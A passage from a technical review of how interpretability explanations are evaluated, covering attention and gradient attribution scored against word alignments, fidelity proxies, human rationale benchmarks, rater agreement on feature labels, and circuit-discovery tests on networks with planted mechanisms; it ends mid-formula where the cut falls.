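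This weighted gradient can be positive or negative. An older method, the gradient norm, uses only the size of the gradient. Because gradients can be erratic, Ding and colleagues also tried a smoothed version, adding random noise to the embeddings 30 times and averaging the scores.

They reported that the smoothed weighted gradient lowered the error rate by 10 to 20 points compared with attention. For the Transformer, the reductions ranged from about 10 to 23 points across three language pairs. They varied more for a convolutional network, an older design, whose English-to-French error rate fell by only 2.6 points. The improvement depended on smoothing. On German-to-English translation, the Transformer's error rate was 53.4 per cent with attention, 77.7 with the plain weighted gradient and 36.4 with the smoothed one. Tuning the noise level on 30 of the German–English test sentences may have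 improved the results slightly.

Ding and colleagues also let the networks translate freely and scored their word links against those of an automatic aligner. The Transformer's error rate with smoothed gradients fell to 26.6 per cent. Ding and colleagues suggested that networks translate more literally than people, which makes the words easier to align, and that forced decoding may produce noisier behaviour. But this test used no human alignments, so it measures only how well the network's links agree with the aligner's.

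### Two readings of a high error rate

An explanation may have a high error rate because it is wrong. For example, the network may produce *we* because of *Wir*, while the explanation attributes it to the full stop. Alternatively, the explanation may be right, and the network does not translate by the correspondences that people see.

The gradient results partly support the first reading. The Transformer was the same throughout, so its high error rate under attention cannot mean that it had learned nothing like word correspondences. But more than a third of the error remained unexplained. Ding and colleagues named three possible sources: the network might not have learned the correspondences, the method might not have recovered them, or the alignment itself might be ambiguous. They could not separate these sources, and they advised researchers to avoid word alignment as a benchmark for such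 methods and to use simpler tasks with a clear answer, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found evidence for the second reading. They examined the wrong links that attention produced in a German–English Transformer, again on the 508 sentences. In 60.6 per cent of the errors, attention linked a target word to the final punctuation or to the marker that ends the source sentence. Each attention weight multiplies a vector (a list of numbers) for one source position, and the end marker's vector was almost zero. So when the marker had a large weight, the network took almost nothing from the source at that step and relied on the words it had already produced. In one of five training runs, the network used the final punctuation mark this way instead.

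One of their sentences translates *kolleginnen und kollegen* as *ladies and gentlemen*. Before predicting *gentlemen*, the network has already produced *ladies and*, and adding a little noise to those words had a large effect on its prediction. An annotator would probably link *gentlemen* to *kollegen*. A faithful explanation would give much of the credit to *ladies*, but a word alignment can't express this because it links words in the translation only to words in the source.

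Ferrando and Costa-jussà concluded that attention is well suited to explaining translation models despite its alignment errors. Their evidence supports this only if the reader also knows the size of the vectors. Someone who looked at the weights alone would think the full stop had produced *gentlemen*. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also developed methods that ignored the final positions, and Li lists the best error rate among these methods as 22.1 per cent. Ignoring those positions gives better links but hides the steps at which the network made little use of the source.

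Both readings can be true of the same network, and AER does not measure how much each contributes. It compares the explanation with human links, while faithfulness depends on how well the explanation matches what the network does. To infer faithfulness from AER, researchers would need to know how closely the network follows human correspondences, which is what they wanted to learn from the explanation.

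A low error rate is no easier to interpret. These are the results for German–English after combining both directions, all on the same 508 sentences:

| Study | Where the links came from | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zenkel and colleagues | Transformer, all attention averaged | 50.9% |
| Ding and colleagues | Transformer, attention in the last layer | 42.3% |
| Ding and colleagues | Transformer, smoothed weighted gradient | 29.0% |
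| Zenkel and colleagues | added layer | 27.1% |
| Ding and colleagues | convolutional network, smoothed weighted gradient | 22.3% |
| Zenkel and colleagues | GIZA++, no translation network | 21.4% |
| Zenkel and colleagues | added layer, weights adjusted for each sentence | 21.2% |

GIZA++ has no access to the networks. Its links, if presented as an explanation of the Transformer, would score better than every attribution method in the table, although they would be the same for any network that produced the same translation. Agreement with human alignments is therefore not, by itself, evidence that an explanation is faithful.

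An accurate explanation can also be marked down for disagreeing with human alignments. In another of Ding and colleagues' examples, the German word *nur* (only) strongly lowered the probability of *should*, and the human translation left *nur* out. The gradient norm ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, so it gave *nur* a high score. They counted this as a flaw because people link only words that translate each other. They were right about alignment, but someone who wants to know what influenced the network would want the explanation to include *nur*.

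Human links are more informative about a network when it has few other ways to find the right word. The same speech mentions a Mr Burtone, a rare name that the network splits into pieces. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the network predicted the first piece almost entirely from the source sentence. An attribution method that connected that piece to an unrelated German word would be suspect. But using the human link here is justified only by a separate experiment on the network.

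### Training attention to match alignments

The most direct way to get a low error rate is to train attention on alignments. Li compares two results from a 2019 study by Garg and colleagues. Averaging the attention in the best layer of a Transformer gave error rates of 32.6 per cent for German–English and 17.0 per cent for French–English. Training a single attention head to reproduce word alignments from GIZA++ cut these to 16.0 and 4.6 per cent.

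The score improves because the head has learned to imitate an aligner. The network's other heads and layers can still use the source in whatever way helps them translate. Even if the trained head matched the human links perfectly, the network might still produce *gentlemen* because of *ladies*. Ferrando and Costa-jussà say that methods trained on alignments are no longer interesting for interpretability.

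Training could make an explanation more faithful if it changed how the network translates. Zenkel and colleagues describe a system by Alkhouli and colleagues that trains one head on GIZA++ links and then uses that head's attention while translating, so the links affect the output. AER would still be the wrong test, since it would be the same if the system ignored the head. Researchers would need to change the links and see whether the translation changed. Training may also make translations worse. Ding and colleagues mention an earlier finding that it sometimes causes a network to lose important information.

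### Scoring explanations by what the network would choose

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure called fidelity that needs no human alignments. They reasoned that if an explanation has found the words that matter, those words should be enough to predict what the network will choose.

They tested this in several steps:

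1. At each point in a translation, the attribution method scores all the source words and all the target words so far.
2. The researchers keep the k highest-scoring words on each side, usually just one.
3. They train a second, smaller network, called a proxy, to predict the first network's choice from those words alone.
4. They test the proxy on new sentences.

The result is a perplexity. If Q is the probability that the proxy gives to the network's actual choice, and N is the number of choices tested, then

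perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log Q)

Lower perplexity is better. A perfect proxy has a perplexity of 1, and one that always gives the right word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. They tried three designs of proxy, because a high perplexity might come from a poor proxy rather than a poor explanation. They mostly used a design built on attention, but all three gave similar results.

Li and colleagues compared four attribution methods: attention, the gradient norm, the weighted gradient and prediction difference. Prediction difference replaces a word's embedding with zeros and measures how far the probability of the chosen word falls. They also calculated AER on three sets of hand-aligned sentences. For Chinese they used two networks, one trained on a small collection of text and the other on part of a much larger collection.

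| Method | Chinese, small: perplexity | Chinese, small: AER | Chinese, large: perplexity | Chinese, large: AER | German: perplexity | German: AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 10.8 | 50.6% | 7.7 | 32.7% | 5.4 | 34.1% |
| Gradient norm | 19.0 | 52.9% | 16.5 | 49.3% | 15.1 | 48.1% |
| Attention | 30.8 | 55.0% | 27.3 | 42.1% | 17.0 | 48.7% |
| Weighted gradient | 180.9 | 79.2% | 263.5 | 79.2% | 194.7 | 73.5% |

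Ranking the methods by fidelity gave the same order on all three tasks. Ranking them by AER gave that order on two, but on the larger Chinese task attention came out ahead of the gradient norm by 7 points. The weighted gradient came last in every ranking, but it was tested without smoothing, and that version had also done very badly on Ding and colleagues' Transformer. The result is therefore weak evidence about the smoothed version they recommended.

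Li and colleagues described fidelity as objective and AER as subjective, and wrote that AER's ranking depends heavily on the task. A single swap across three tasks is weak evidence for that. The evidence that fidelity gives consistent rankings is stronger, though it doesn't show that fidelity is a valid measure. Fidelity's ranking also stayed the same on three further translation tasks, with more words kept, and with different amounts of training text. When Li and colleagues drew random test sets from one Chinese task, the ranking held at least 97 per cent of the time, even with only 1 per cent as much test data.

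Fidelity also covers words that AER leaves out. In one example, the English translation says that airfields were crowded "as a result of" flight delays, while the Chinese only lists the two facts. Annotators left the phrase unaligned, so there is no human link to compare with an explanation of why the network wrote it. Unaligned words made up 7.8 per cent of the target words in the smaller Chinese set, 4.7 per cent in the larger one and 9.2 per cent in the German one. These shares are modest, but the words are some of the most interesting to explain because the network has to produce them without a direct counterpart in the source. The percentages exclude words like *gentlemen*, which are also a problem for AER because they have a human link but depend heavily on the words before them.

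### What the fidelity measure assumes

A proxy shows whether the chosen words are enough to predict the network's choice, but not whether the network used them. Suppose a network uses the surname *Kerr* in the source to write *Kerr* in the translation, and that in the training text *Kerr* always follows *Miranda*. An explanation that picked out *Miranda* instead would let the proxy predict the surname just as well. Links from GIZA++ might also score well on fidelity, since a word's usual translation is a good clue to it, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

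The reason they suggested for the success of prediction difference fits this concern. Across the training text, the method produced 1.62 million distinct combinations of chosen words and predicted word, compared with 1.97 million for attention and 2.62 million for the weighted gradient. Its patterns recurred more often, which makes them easier for a proxy to learn. The measure may therefore favour regular explanations, whether or not they are accurate.

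As a baseline, Li and colleagues also gave the chosen words alone to the original network, instead of a trained proxy, and checked whether it made the same choice. By this measure, attention beat the gradient norm on the larger Chinese task, and all four methods ranked in the same order as under AER. Attention also came out ahead on the larger German task, where AER had put it slightly behind. The one disagreement between fidelity and AER thus depended on using a trained proxy.

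They trusted the baseline less because its perplexities were very high, from 165 to more than 6,000 on the larger tasks. The network had learned from whole sentences and performed badly on fragments, which made it hard to tell good explanations from bad ones. This is a sound reason to prefer a proxy, which avoids the problem by being a different network trained on different input. But that difference also makes the proxy's behaviour less direct evidence about the original network. Both versions also assume that a fixed number of separate words can explain a choice, so an explanation gets no credit for showing how the words combine.

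### Alignments in large language models

General-purpose language models now translate too, reading the instructions, the source and the translation so far as one continuous text. They have no separate attention from target words to source words, so researchers have to look for individual heads that behave like an aligner. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, found a small number of these heads in every model they studied, and largely the same ones across language pairs. Removing these heads made translation much worse, while removing other heads at random had little effect.

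*AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) uses such heads to translate live speech. GPT-5-mini aligned some sample sentences, and the developers scored every head in a Gemma model by how often its highest weight fell on the aligned word. They kept the best eight for each language pair. On a small set of test sentences, 81 per cent of the attention went to parts of the prompt outside the source sentence, much as attention in older networks had gathered on the full stop. The developers used only the attention that fell on the source. This is reasonable for tracking the speaker, but it doesn't explain what the rest of the attention does.

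The reference in that project came from a language model instead of human annotators. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes another project that used a language model as its aligner. When the researchers replaced the aligner with a different model, 13 of the top 15 heads for Chinese stayed the same. A person checked 50 English–Chinese examples and found that one of the main errors was linking text that should have had no counterpart, such as the model's own comments. Both aligners could make this error, so their agreement does not rule it out.

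Other researchers start with interventions and use alignment later, if at all. *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) first identifies the attention heads that translation depends on, then describes what they do, partly by how they attend to corresponding words. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that language models translate through a shared internal space of features, which would fit poorly with a word-by-word account.

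Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, found their heads without alignments. They gave models a few example translations followed by a new sentence, then corrupted the examples by putting the translations into the wrong languages or replacing them with unrelated sentences. They restored the normal activity of one head at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct next word recovered. Between 5 and 10 heads, fewer than 1 per cent of the total, stood out. One group mainly controlled the output language, and another mainly controlled whether the output kept the meaning of the source. Switching off 1 per cent of these heads damaged translation far more than switching off random ones.

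The heads that Liu and colleagues had found in a small Qwen model were not among them. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the different aims of the two searches, and the design of their experiment suggests how it could happen. The normal and spoiled prompts end with the same sentence to translate, so a head that matches words in that sentence with words in the output may behave much the same in both. Restoring its normal activity would then change little. Heads found by alignment and heads found with spoiled examples can therefore both matter to translation.

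## Human judgments as references for explanations of other models

Researchers scored explanations of translation networks against references that annotators had made for another purpose. For other models, researchers have collected human judgments specifically to score explanations. Some annotators mark a rationale, the words in a text that justify its label. Others judge how well a written description fits a neuron or an SAE feature.

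### Marking the words that justify a label

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven datasets with human rationales into one benchmark. The tasks include judging whether a film review is positive or whether a clinical trial reported an effect, and checking a claim against Wikipedia. In the largest dataset, e-SNLI, annotators marked the words showing that one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

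Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.62 for yes/no questions about a passage to 0.85 for checking claims, though the 0.85 comes from only 24 documents. For the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared each of two annotators with their majority vote. A majority of two presumably means that both marked the word, so each annotator will have marked nearly everything in the reference. Recall was indeed 0.989, while precision was 0.693. Och and Ney's annotators had zero error against their merged alignments for a similar reason.

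ERASER measures plausibility by comparing a model's rationale with the human one, mostly through precision and recall over words. If a method scores every word instead of selecting some, the benchmark uses the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when the words people marked have the highest scores.

The faithfulness scores need no human rationale. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer after reading the whole text x, and let r be the rationale. Then

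comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for a film review. The probability falls to 0.30 without the rationale and to 0.85 with the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.60, which is good because a large drop means the prediction depended on those words. Sufficiency is the second drop, 0.05, which is also good because a small drop means the words were nearly enough by themselves.

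DeYoung and colleagues scored attention weights and LIME as explanations of the same trained model on each of seven datasets. LIME changes the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output. Attention agreed better with people on five datasets, but LIME did better on both faithfulness scores on all seven. For film reviews, attention scored 0.417 on agreement (AUPRC) and 0.129 on comprehensiveness, one of the faithfulness scores, while LIME scored 0.280 and 0.187. Choosing the method that agreed better with people would therefore usually have meant choosing the less faithful one. However, LIME has an advantage on the faithfulness scores because they use altered texts, which LIME also learns from.

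### Testing the human rationales

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied the faithfulness scores to the human rationales themselves. They used six datasets, four of them from ERASER, and redefined sufficiency so that higher is better. For RoBERTa, the most accurate model they tested, the rationales' comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5. On five of the six datasets, the rationales were also less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler models.

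Some of the low scores came from annotators' mistakes. In one abusive comment, the annotator marked one insult but missed another. Deleting the marked insult barely affected the model's output, so comprehensiveness was 0.001. In another case, the annotator was right. One sentence has a man who *sits* on a couch and the other has him *laying* down, but the model had not learned that these two words show the contradiction, and sufficiency was 0.002.

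An empty rationale can also score well. Annotators marked nothing in a harmless comment because it contained no attack. Its sufficiency was 0.971, since the model predicts "no attack" even when it receives no text. Carton and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each rationale with an empty one:

normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of empty) / (1 − sufficiency of empty)

The corrected score is 0 for an empty rationale and 1 for a rationale that fully preserves the prediction. By this measure, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than no text.

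Carton and colleagues also measured RoBERTa's accuracy when it read only the human rationales, with and without retraining it on rationales. On four of the six datasets, at least one of these versions was more accurate than the model that read the full text. Many human rationales therefore contain good evidence for the correct label, but they do not show what a particular model relied on. The team concluded that researchers cannot simply treat human rationales as a gold standard.

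### How much rationales vary

Agreement is lower on more subjective tasks. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.49 for rationales in HateXplain, an English collection of social media posts in which three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Agreement was 0.62 in a Portuguese collection with two expert annotators. Both figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

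*Learning to Explain* (2026) gives a much higher alpha of 0.84 for film reviews, and 0.64 for judgments of whether a sentence is grammatical. But its annotators checked rationales that a language model had already written, a practice Melamed had avoided. Two people who correct the same draft will probably agree more than two who start without one.

People can also mark the same words for different reasons. *LiTEx* (2025) sorted the written explanations for 1,002 e-SNLI items into eight kinds of reasoning. Each item had one label and three explanations, and in 61.2 per cent of the items the explanations used more than one kind of reasoning. In one example, two people marked *sweatshirt* and *tank top*. One wrote that people do not usually wear them together, and the other wrote that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Agreement on marked words can therefore overstate agreement on why a label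 is right.

Annotators can also mark many of the same words and still choose different labels. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain posts that some annotators called hate speech and others called offensive. Annotators who chose different labels shared 58.6 per cent of their marked words on average, about the same as those who chose the same label (56.8 per cent). Muhumuza and colleagues infer that the annotators had read the posts carefully and drew the line between offence and hatred in different places. The overlap is good evidence that the annotators were paying attention, but it doesn't rule out that some had misunderstood the definition of hate speech. A short post may have few words worth marking, and an annotator who had misunderstood the definition would probably mark the same ones.

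A score against the annotators' majority may stop being useful when agreement among annotators is low. Muscato and colleagues trained some models to put attention on the words that most annotators had marked, and others to put it on randomly sampled words. On the Portuguese posts, training on the majority's words gave a much better overlap score, 0.716 against 0.373. On the English posts, training on random words did slightly better, 0.557 against 0.539. Low agreement on the English posts is only a likely explanation for this difference, because each model was trained once and the two collections differ in many ways.

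### Predicting where a feature is active

The answer key for a feature's label is the network's own recorded activity, so people do not decide what is correct. Researchers usually score a label as follows:

1. They run many passages through the network and record how active the feature is on each word.
2. A language model reads the passages with the highest activity and writes a label.
3. The researchers choose other passages, including some on which the feature is inactive.
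4. A rater, who may be a person or another language model, reads the label and these passages and predicts the activity.
5. The researchers compare the predictions with the recorded activity.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes three versions of the rater's task. In simulation, the rater predicts activity on a scale from 0 to 10. In detection, the rater decides whether each passage contains the concept. In fuzzing, some words are marked and the rater decides whether the marks are right. In an example from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the label is about the "tight end" position in American football, so marks on *tight end* are correct, and marks on *about* and *men* in a sentence about coaches are wrong.

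A rater's mistake lowers the score of a good label, and a rater can also succeed without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that simple fuzzing rules based on the position or number of the marks were more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model that did read the labels. Many of the answers could be worked out from how researchers had built the test items, so a high fuzzing score on such items is weak evidence that a label is good.

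### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose a feature is active on exactly the 20 passages, out of 10,000, that mention a borzoi. Another 180 passages mention other dogs, and 5 of the borzoi passages are about dog shows. For a label for the feature, recall is the share of passages activating the feature that fit the label, and precision is the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature.

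| Label | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | F-measure (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| borzois | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| dogs | 1.00 | 0.10 | 98.2% | 0.18 |
| borzois at dog shows | 0.25 | 1.00 | 99.85% | 0.40 |

The explanation "dogs" has perfect recall, but nine in ten of the passages it covers don't activate the feature. "Borzois at dog shows" has perfect precision but misses three quarters of the feature's activity. Both have very high accuracy because almost all passages contain no dogs and don't activate the feature.

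*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) points out that perhaps the most common human test measures only recall. In this test, researchers show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits them. People would agree that "dogs" fits the 20 borzoi passages, even if the neuron responds only to borzois.

Adding a few random passages does not help much. If the rater sees the 20 active passages and 20 random ones, there is about a 70 per cent chance that none of the random ones mentions another kind of dog. In that case, "dogs" and "borzois" get identical scores. Several well-known studies of language models used samples like this, with half highly active passages and half random ones.

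Oikarinen and colleagues turned the problem into two tests, both starting from a correct list of the inputs that contain a neuron's concept. For the missing labels test, they removed about half the inputs from the list at random to imitate a label that is too narrow. For the extra labels test, they added random inputs until the list was about twice as long, to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. To pass, a score had to fall noticeably for more than 90 per cent of neurons, both in real networks and in simulations. Only 5 of the 18 scores they tried clearly passed.

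| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | correlation, cosine similarity, F-measure, intersection over union, AUPRC |
| Did not reliably detect labels that are too broad | recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on half-active, half-random samples |
| Did not reliably detect labels that are too narrow | precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, mean activation difference |
| Failed both tests | accuracy, Spearman correlation (on either kind of sample) |

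Two more scores gave unclear results. One was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen active input gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen inactive one. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* still uses it for both detection and fuzzing. Scores failed mainly because neurons were rarely active. When a neuron was active on more than a tenth of the inputs, every score except recall passed the extra labels test. The problem is especially serious for SAE features, which are designed to be active rarely.

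Oikarinen and colleagues also ranked labels for neurons with known concepts, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. Correlation was best at scoring correct labels above incorrect ones, with 0.88 out of a perfect 1, while recall got 0.67. They describe their tests as a minimum requirement, and they have doubts about cosine similarity, which passed both tests but depends heavily on a neuron's average activity.

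Even a passing score cannot show which of two labels is right if both fit all the same inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word might respond to doctors or to men, and only a response to doctors would suggest that the model infers gender from the job. Raters could agree perfectly on either label. Researchers would need new sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs to tell which is right.

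### How closely raters agree

In a second study, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, paid online workers to say which images contained a concept. They chose clear concepts, such as lizards, and the workers were still wrong about 13 per cent of the time. For a rare concept this is a serious problem. Suppose 1 per cent of images contain a lizard and errors are random. If two workers both say that an image contains one, the chance that they are right is

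0.01 × 0.87² / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) = 0.31

If three workers agree, the probability that the lizard is present rises to 0.75. A majority vote would count the lizard as present in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues used this calculation to combine ratings, but replaced the fixed prior of 1 per cent with an estimate for each image from SigLIP, a model that matches images to text. This cut the number of ratings they needed by a factor of about five.

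They also report that people and SigLIP ranked methods for labelling neurons in a similar order. The order was identical for one of the two networks. For the other, the method SigLIP ranked fourth came second when the human ratings were combined without SigLIP's estimates, though its lead over the third-placed method was within the margin of error. Adding the estimates moved it to third, so part of the agreement comes from using SigLIP's judgments in both rankings.

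Language models now do most of the rating for text features, and researchers have compared them with small groups of people. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), raters looked for the one passage in a group that did not activate the feature. Two people's scores for 40 features correlated at 0.87. In a larger comparison, five language models' scores correlated with human scores at 0.64 to 0.84. The larger models' scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.85 to 0.91. These models may share mistakes that people do not make, but each human score also came from only 10 to 20 trials, compared with 100 for the models, which alone would lower the correlation with people.

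*C²R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini made the same predictions as human raters 97.3 per cent of the time, but the resulting feature scores had a correlation of only 0.74. Each person made 450 predictions for 30 features, or about 15 per feature. One mismatch can therefore change a feature's score by almost 7 points, which matters a lot if most features have similar scores. A study that uses raters to rank features should rely on the correlation.

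How much raters agree also depends on what they are asked. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers had a weighted kappa of 0.84 when they rated how plausible 40 feature interpretations were, but 0.58 when they chose a label for a relation.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) used a formal test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator. Three graduate students and a language model matched 100 feature descriptions to sets of text. To pass, the model had to agree with the remaining annotators about as well as the student it would replace, with a margin in its favour because it costs less. It passed against all three students. This supports using the model for that task, but it doesn't show that the students' or the model's matches were correct.

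### Keeping more than one answer

Researchers who accept that annotators may legitimately differ need a way to score against several answers. Barbara Plank called such differences "human label variation" in 2022. According to Muhumuza and colleagues, she objected to treating real variation as noise.

One of Muscato and colleagues' examples shows how much the method matters. Three people marked words in a post attacking supporters of immigration. All three marked *immigration*, *islamic*, *progressives* and *globalists*. Two marked *illegal* and two marked *liberal*. Only one marked *culture*, *refugees* and *idiot*. A model trained on majority answers chose the six words that at least two people had marked, while a model trained on the spread of answers chose all nine. The first four rows below are balanced F-measures, and the last is one minus the alignment error rate.

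| Human reference | Six-word answer | Nine-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| words marked by a majority | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| words marked by anyone | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| each annotator separately, best match | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| each annotator separately, average | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| four words required, nine permitted | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No annotator marked all nine words in the answer, but Muscato and colleagues take the answer as a sign that the model captured the diversity of human rationales.

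Scoring against each annotator separately keeps each person's answer whole. This suits phrases and arguments whose parts make sense only together, and it avoids the meaningless combinations that Lambert and Castell found. *LiTEx* does this for written explanations, comparing each one with all the human versions and keeping the best match. However, an output can then get a full score by repeating the mistakes in one careless annotation. Averaging over annotators reduces this risk, but then even a reasonable answer loses points for differing from the others.

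Marking items as required or permitted, the equivalent of sure and possible links, works when there are a few independent options, such as whether to include an article. If one person's mark is enough to make a word permitted, then any word marked by mistake is permitted too. The score may also reward short answers, as AER does. In the example, an answer containing only the four required words would score 1.00.

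A third approach is to compare a model's probabilities with the distribution of annotators' answers. If two of three people call a post hateful, the ideal prediction is 67 per cent. In the 2025 edition of Learning with Disagreements, a shared task for systems that model disagreement, entrants predicted both such distributions and the answers of individual annotators. This approach preserves ambiguity well when there are many annotators who make few errors, but it is much less reliable with three. If each of the three makes random errors 13 per cent of the time on yes/no questions with clear answers, they will split two to one on 34 per cent of items. A model would then score better for being unsure about questions that are not ambiguous.

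Reporting results against the majority vote hides disagreement among annotators. Muhumuza and colleagues found that a model matched the majority on 80 per cent of HateXplain posts with unanimous labels but on only 58 per cent of the others. Training on the distribution of labels did not help. Some of the drop is inevitable, because annotators themselves match the majority only two thirds of the time when they split two to one. Scoring against the majority also gives a model no credit for correctly predicting a split.

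### Asking the same person twice

Repeat annotation can show whether a disagreement is stable. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy, 2023) proposes measuring both how often people agree with each other and how often each person agrees with their own earlier answers. If people disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, they probably have different views. If they also contradict themselves, the item may be ambiguous or difficult, or the annotation may be poor. If both kinds of agreement are high, the task is probably straightforward.

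The interval between rounds of annotation matters because people may remember their earlier answers. Abercrombie and colleagues describe a 2010 study of word alignment in which annotators repeated their work after one week, two weeks or a month. Their consistency fell steadily as the interval grew. Abercrombie and colleagues planned to wait two weeks in their own experiments.

This check helps decide which answers to keep before scoring. If an annotator marks *refugees* once but leaves it out two weeks later, the first mark should not make the word permitted or count as a minority view. There is a better case for keeping a mark that the annotator makes both times. In Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues' project, most disagreements were probably slips, so keeping both annotators' answers would mostly have preserved mistakes.

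Having annotators repeat a task separates slips from stable answers better than it separates errors from real ambiguity, because an annotator who has misunderstood the instructions will make the same mistake twice, while one who sees two good answers may choose a different one each time. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) finds that annotators differ in how often they use each label, so some stable disagreement reflects personal habit rather than the item. Asking people to explain and then review their answers, as in *VariErr NLI*, can help distinguish these cases.

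The same check is less informative for language models. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had two models rate each feature three times at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. A model that gives the same rating each time may be repeating an error. Changing the order of the passages or the wording of the instructions would be a harder test. The two models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.74, so at least one model must often have been some way off the right rating.

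## Testing circuit discovery on models with known mechanisms

Researchers can create a gold standard for circuit discovery by building a known mechanism into a network. They can't mark the correct circuit just by looking at a network, the way annotators can mark the words that justify a label in a text. Building in the mechanism answers Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human references, but it leaves open whether methods that succeed on these networks also succeed on networks that nobody designed.

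### Compiling a program into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. In a transformer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process it at each position separately. The programs use a language called RASP. The compiler turns a RASP operation on single positions into an MLP, and an operation that selects other positions and averages their values into an attention head.

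One of the programs calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input *x a c x*, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An MLP first gives each position a 1 if its letter is "x" and a 0 if not. An attention head then averages these numbers over the current and earlier positions. Layers in a transformer alternate between attention and MLPs, starting with attention, so Tracr adds an attention layer before the first step and an MLP after the second, both of which do nothing.

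The correct circuit therefore contains one MLP, one attention head and the connections that carry the letters in and the fraction out. A discovery method that selects either idle component has made an error.

Compiled networks differ from trained ones, however. This network stores 14 numbers at each position, of which twelve encode the input, one holds the 1 or 0, and one holds the fraction. Trained networks usually pack many features into the same space. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) add that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, so they doubt that researchers can use such networks to tune discovery methods.

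### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues wanted networks with a known mechanism but more ordinary weights than compiled networks have. They took a network compiled from a program and matched each of its working components to a component in a new, larger network. They then trained the new network to respond to interventions as the program would.

Suppose the x-counting network reads *x a c x*, and the researchers replace the activity of its first working component with the activity it has on *a a c x*. According to the program, the last answer should fall from 2/4 to 1/4. Training penalises the new network if the same swap in the matching component produces any other answer.

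An earlier version of this training never tested components that had no match in the program, so those components could help compute the output. The stricter version in Gupta and colleagues' benchmark also swaps the activity of unmatched components and penalises any change in the output. The researchers trained the 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right output every time on validation data. The circuit consists of the attention heads and MLPs that they matched to steps in the program.

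One of the 86 models in the full collection follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2, an early language model. The model's task is indirect object identification, or completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with *Mary*.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits they planted may not be an entirely correct answer key. When they replaced each component's activity with its average, only components in the circuit affected the output, but when they replaced it with zero, components outside the circuit did too. This may be because the training allows a component outside the circuit to contribute the same amount to every output, and zeroing removes that contribution. However, Gupta and colleagues also note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

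Gupta and colleagues then tested five discovery methods. ACDC checks connections one at a time and removes those that make little difference to the output. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a connection without actually replacing it, and a variant with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between two inputs. Subnetwork probing learns which parts to keep, and they ran it once on components and once on connections. ACDC did significantly better than every other method except the integrated-gradients variant. An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

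Plain attribution patching may have done poorly because of how the models were trained. The method relies on gradients, and training the models to perfect agreement left these very small. Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case test, reasoning that a method that fails on such small models will not give faithful results on large ones. But a method could also fail for a reason specific to these models.

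### Scoring a circuit without an answer key

For an ordinary network, researchers ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use this test on four language models and compare the results with those on a network with a planted circuit. For the sentence about Mary and John, the test works as follows:

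1. They run the network and record its margin, which is how much higher it scores *Mary* than *John*.
2. They run it on a counterfactual sentence, such as one with the names exchanged, and record its internal activity.
3. They run the original sentence again, but every connection outside the circuit now carries the activity from the counterfactual sentence.
4. They compare the new margin with the original one.

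If m is the margin, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ an empty circuit, with every connection replaced, then

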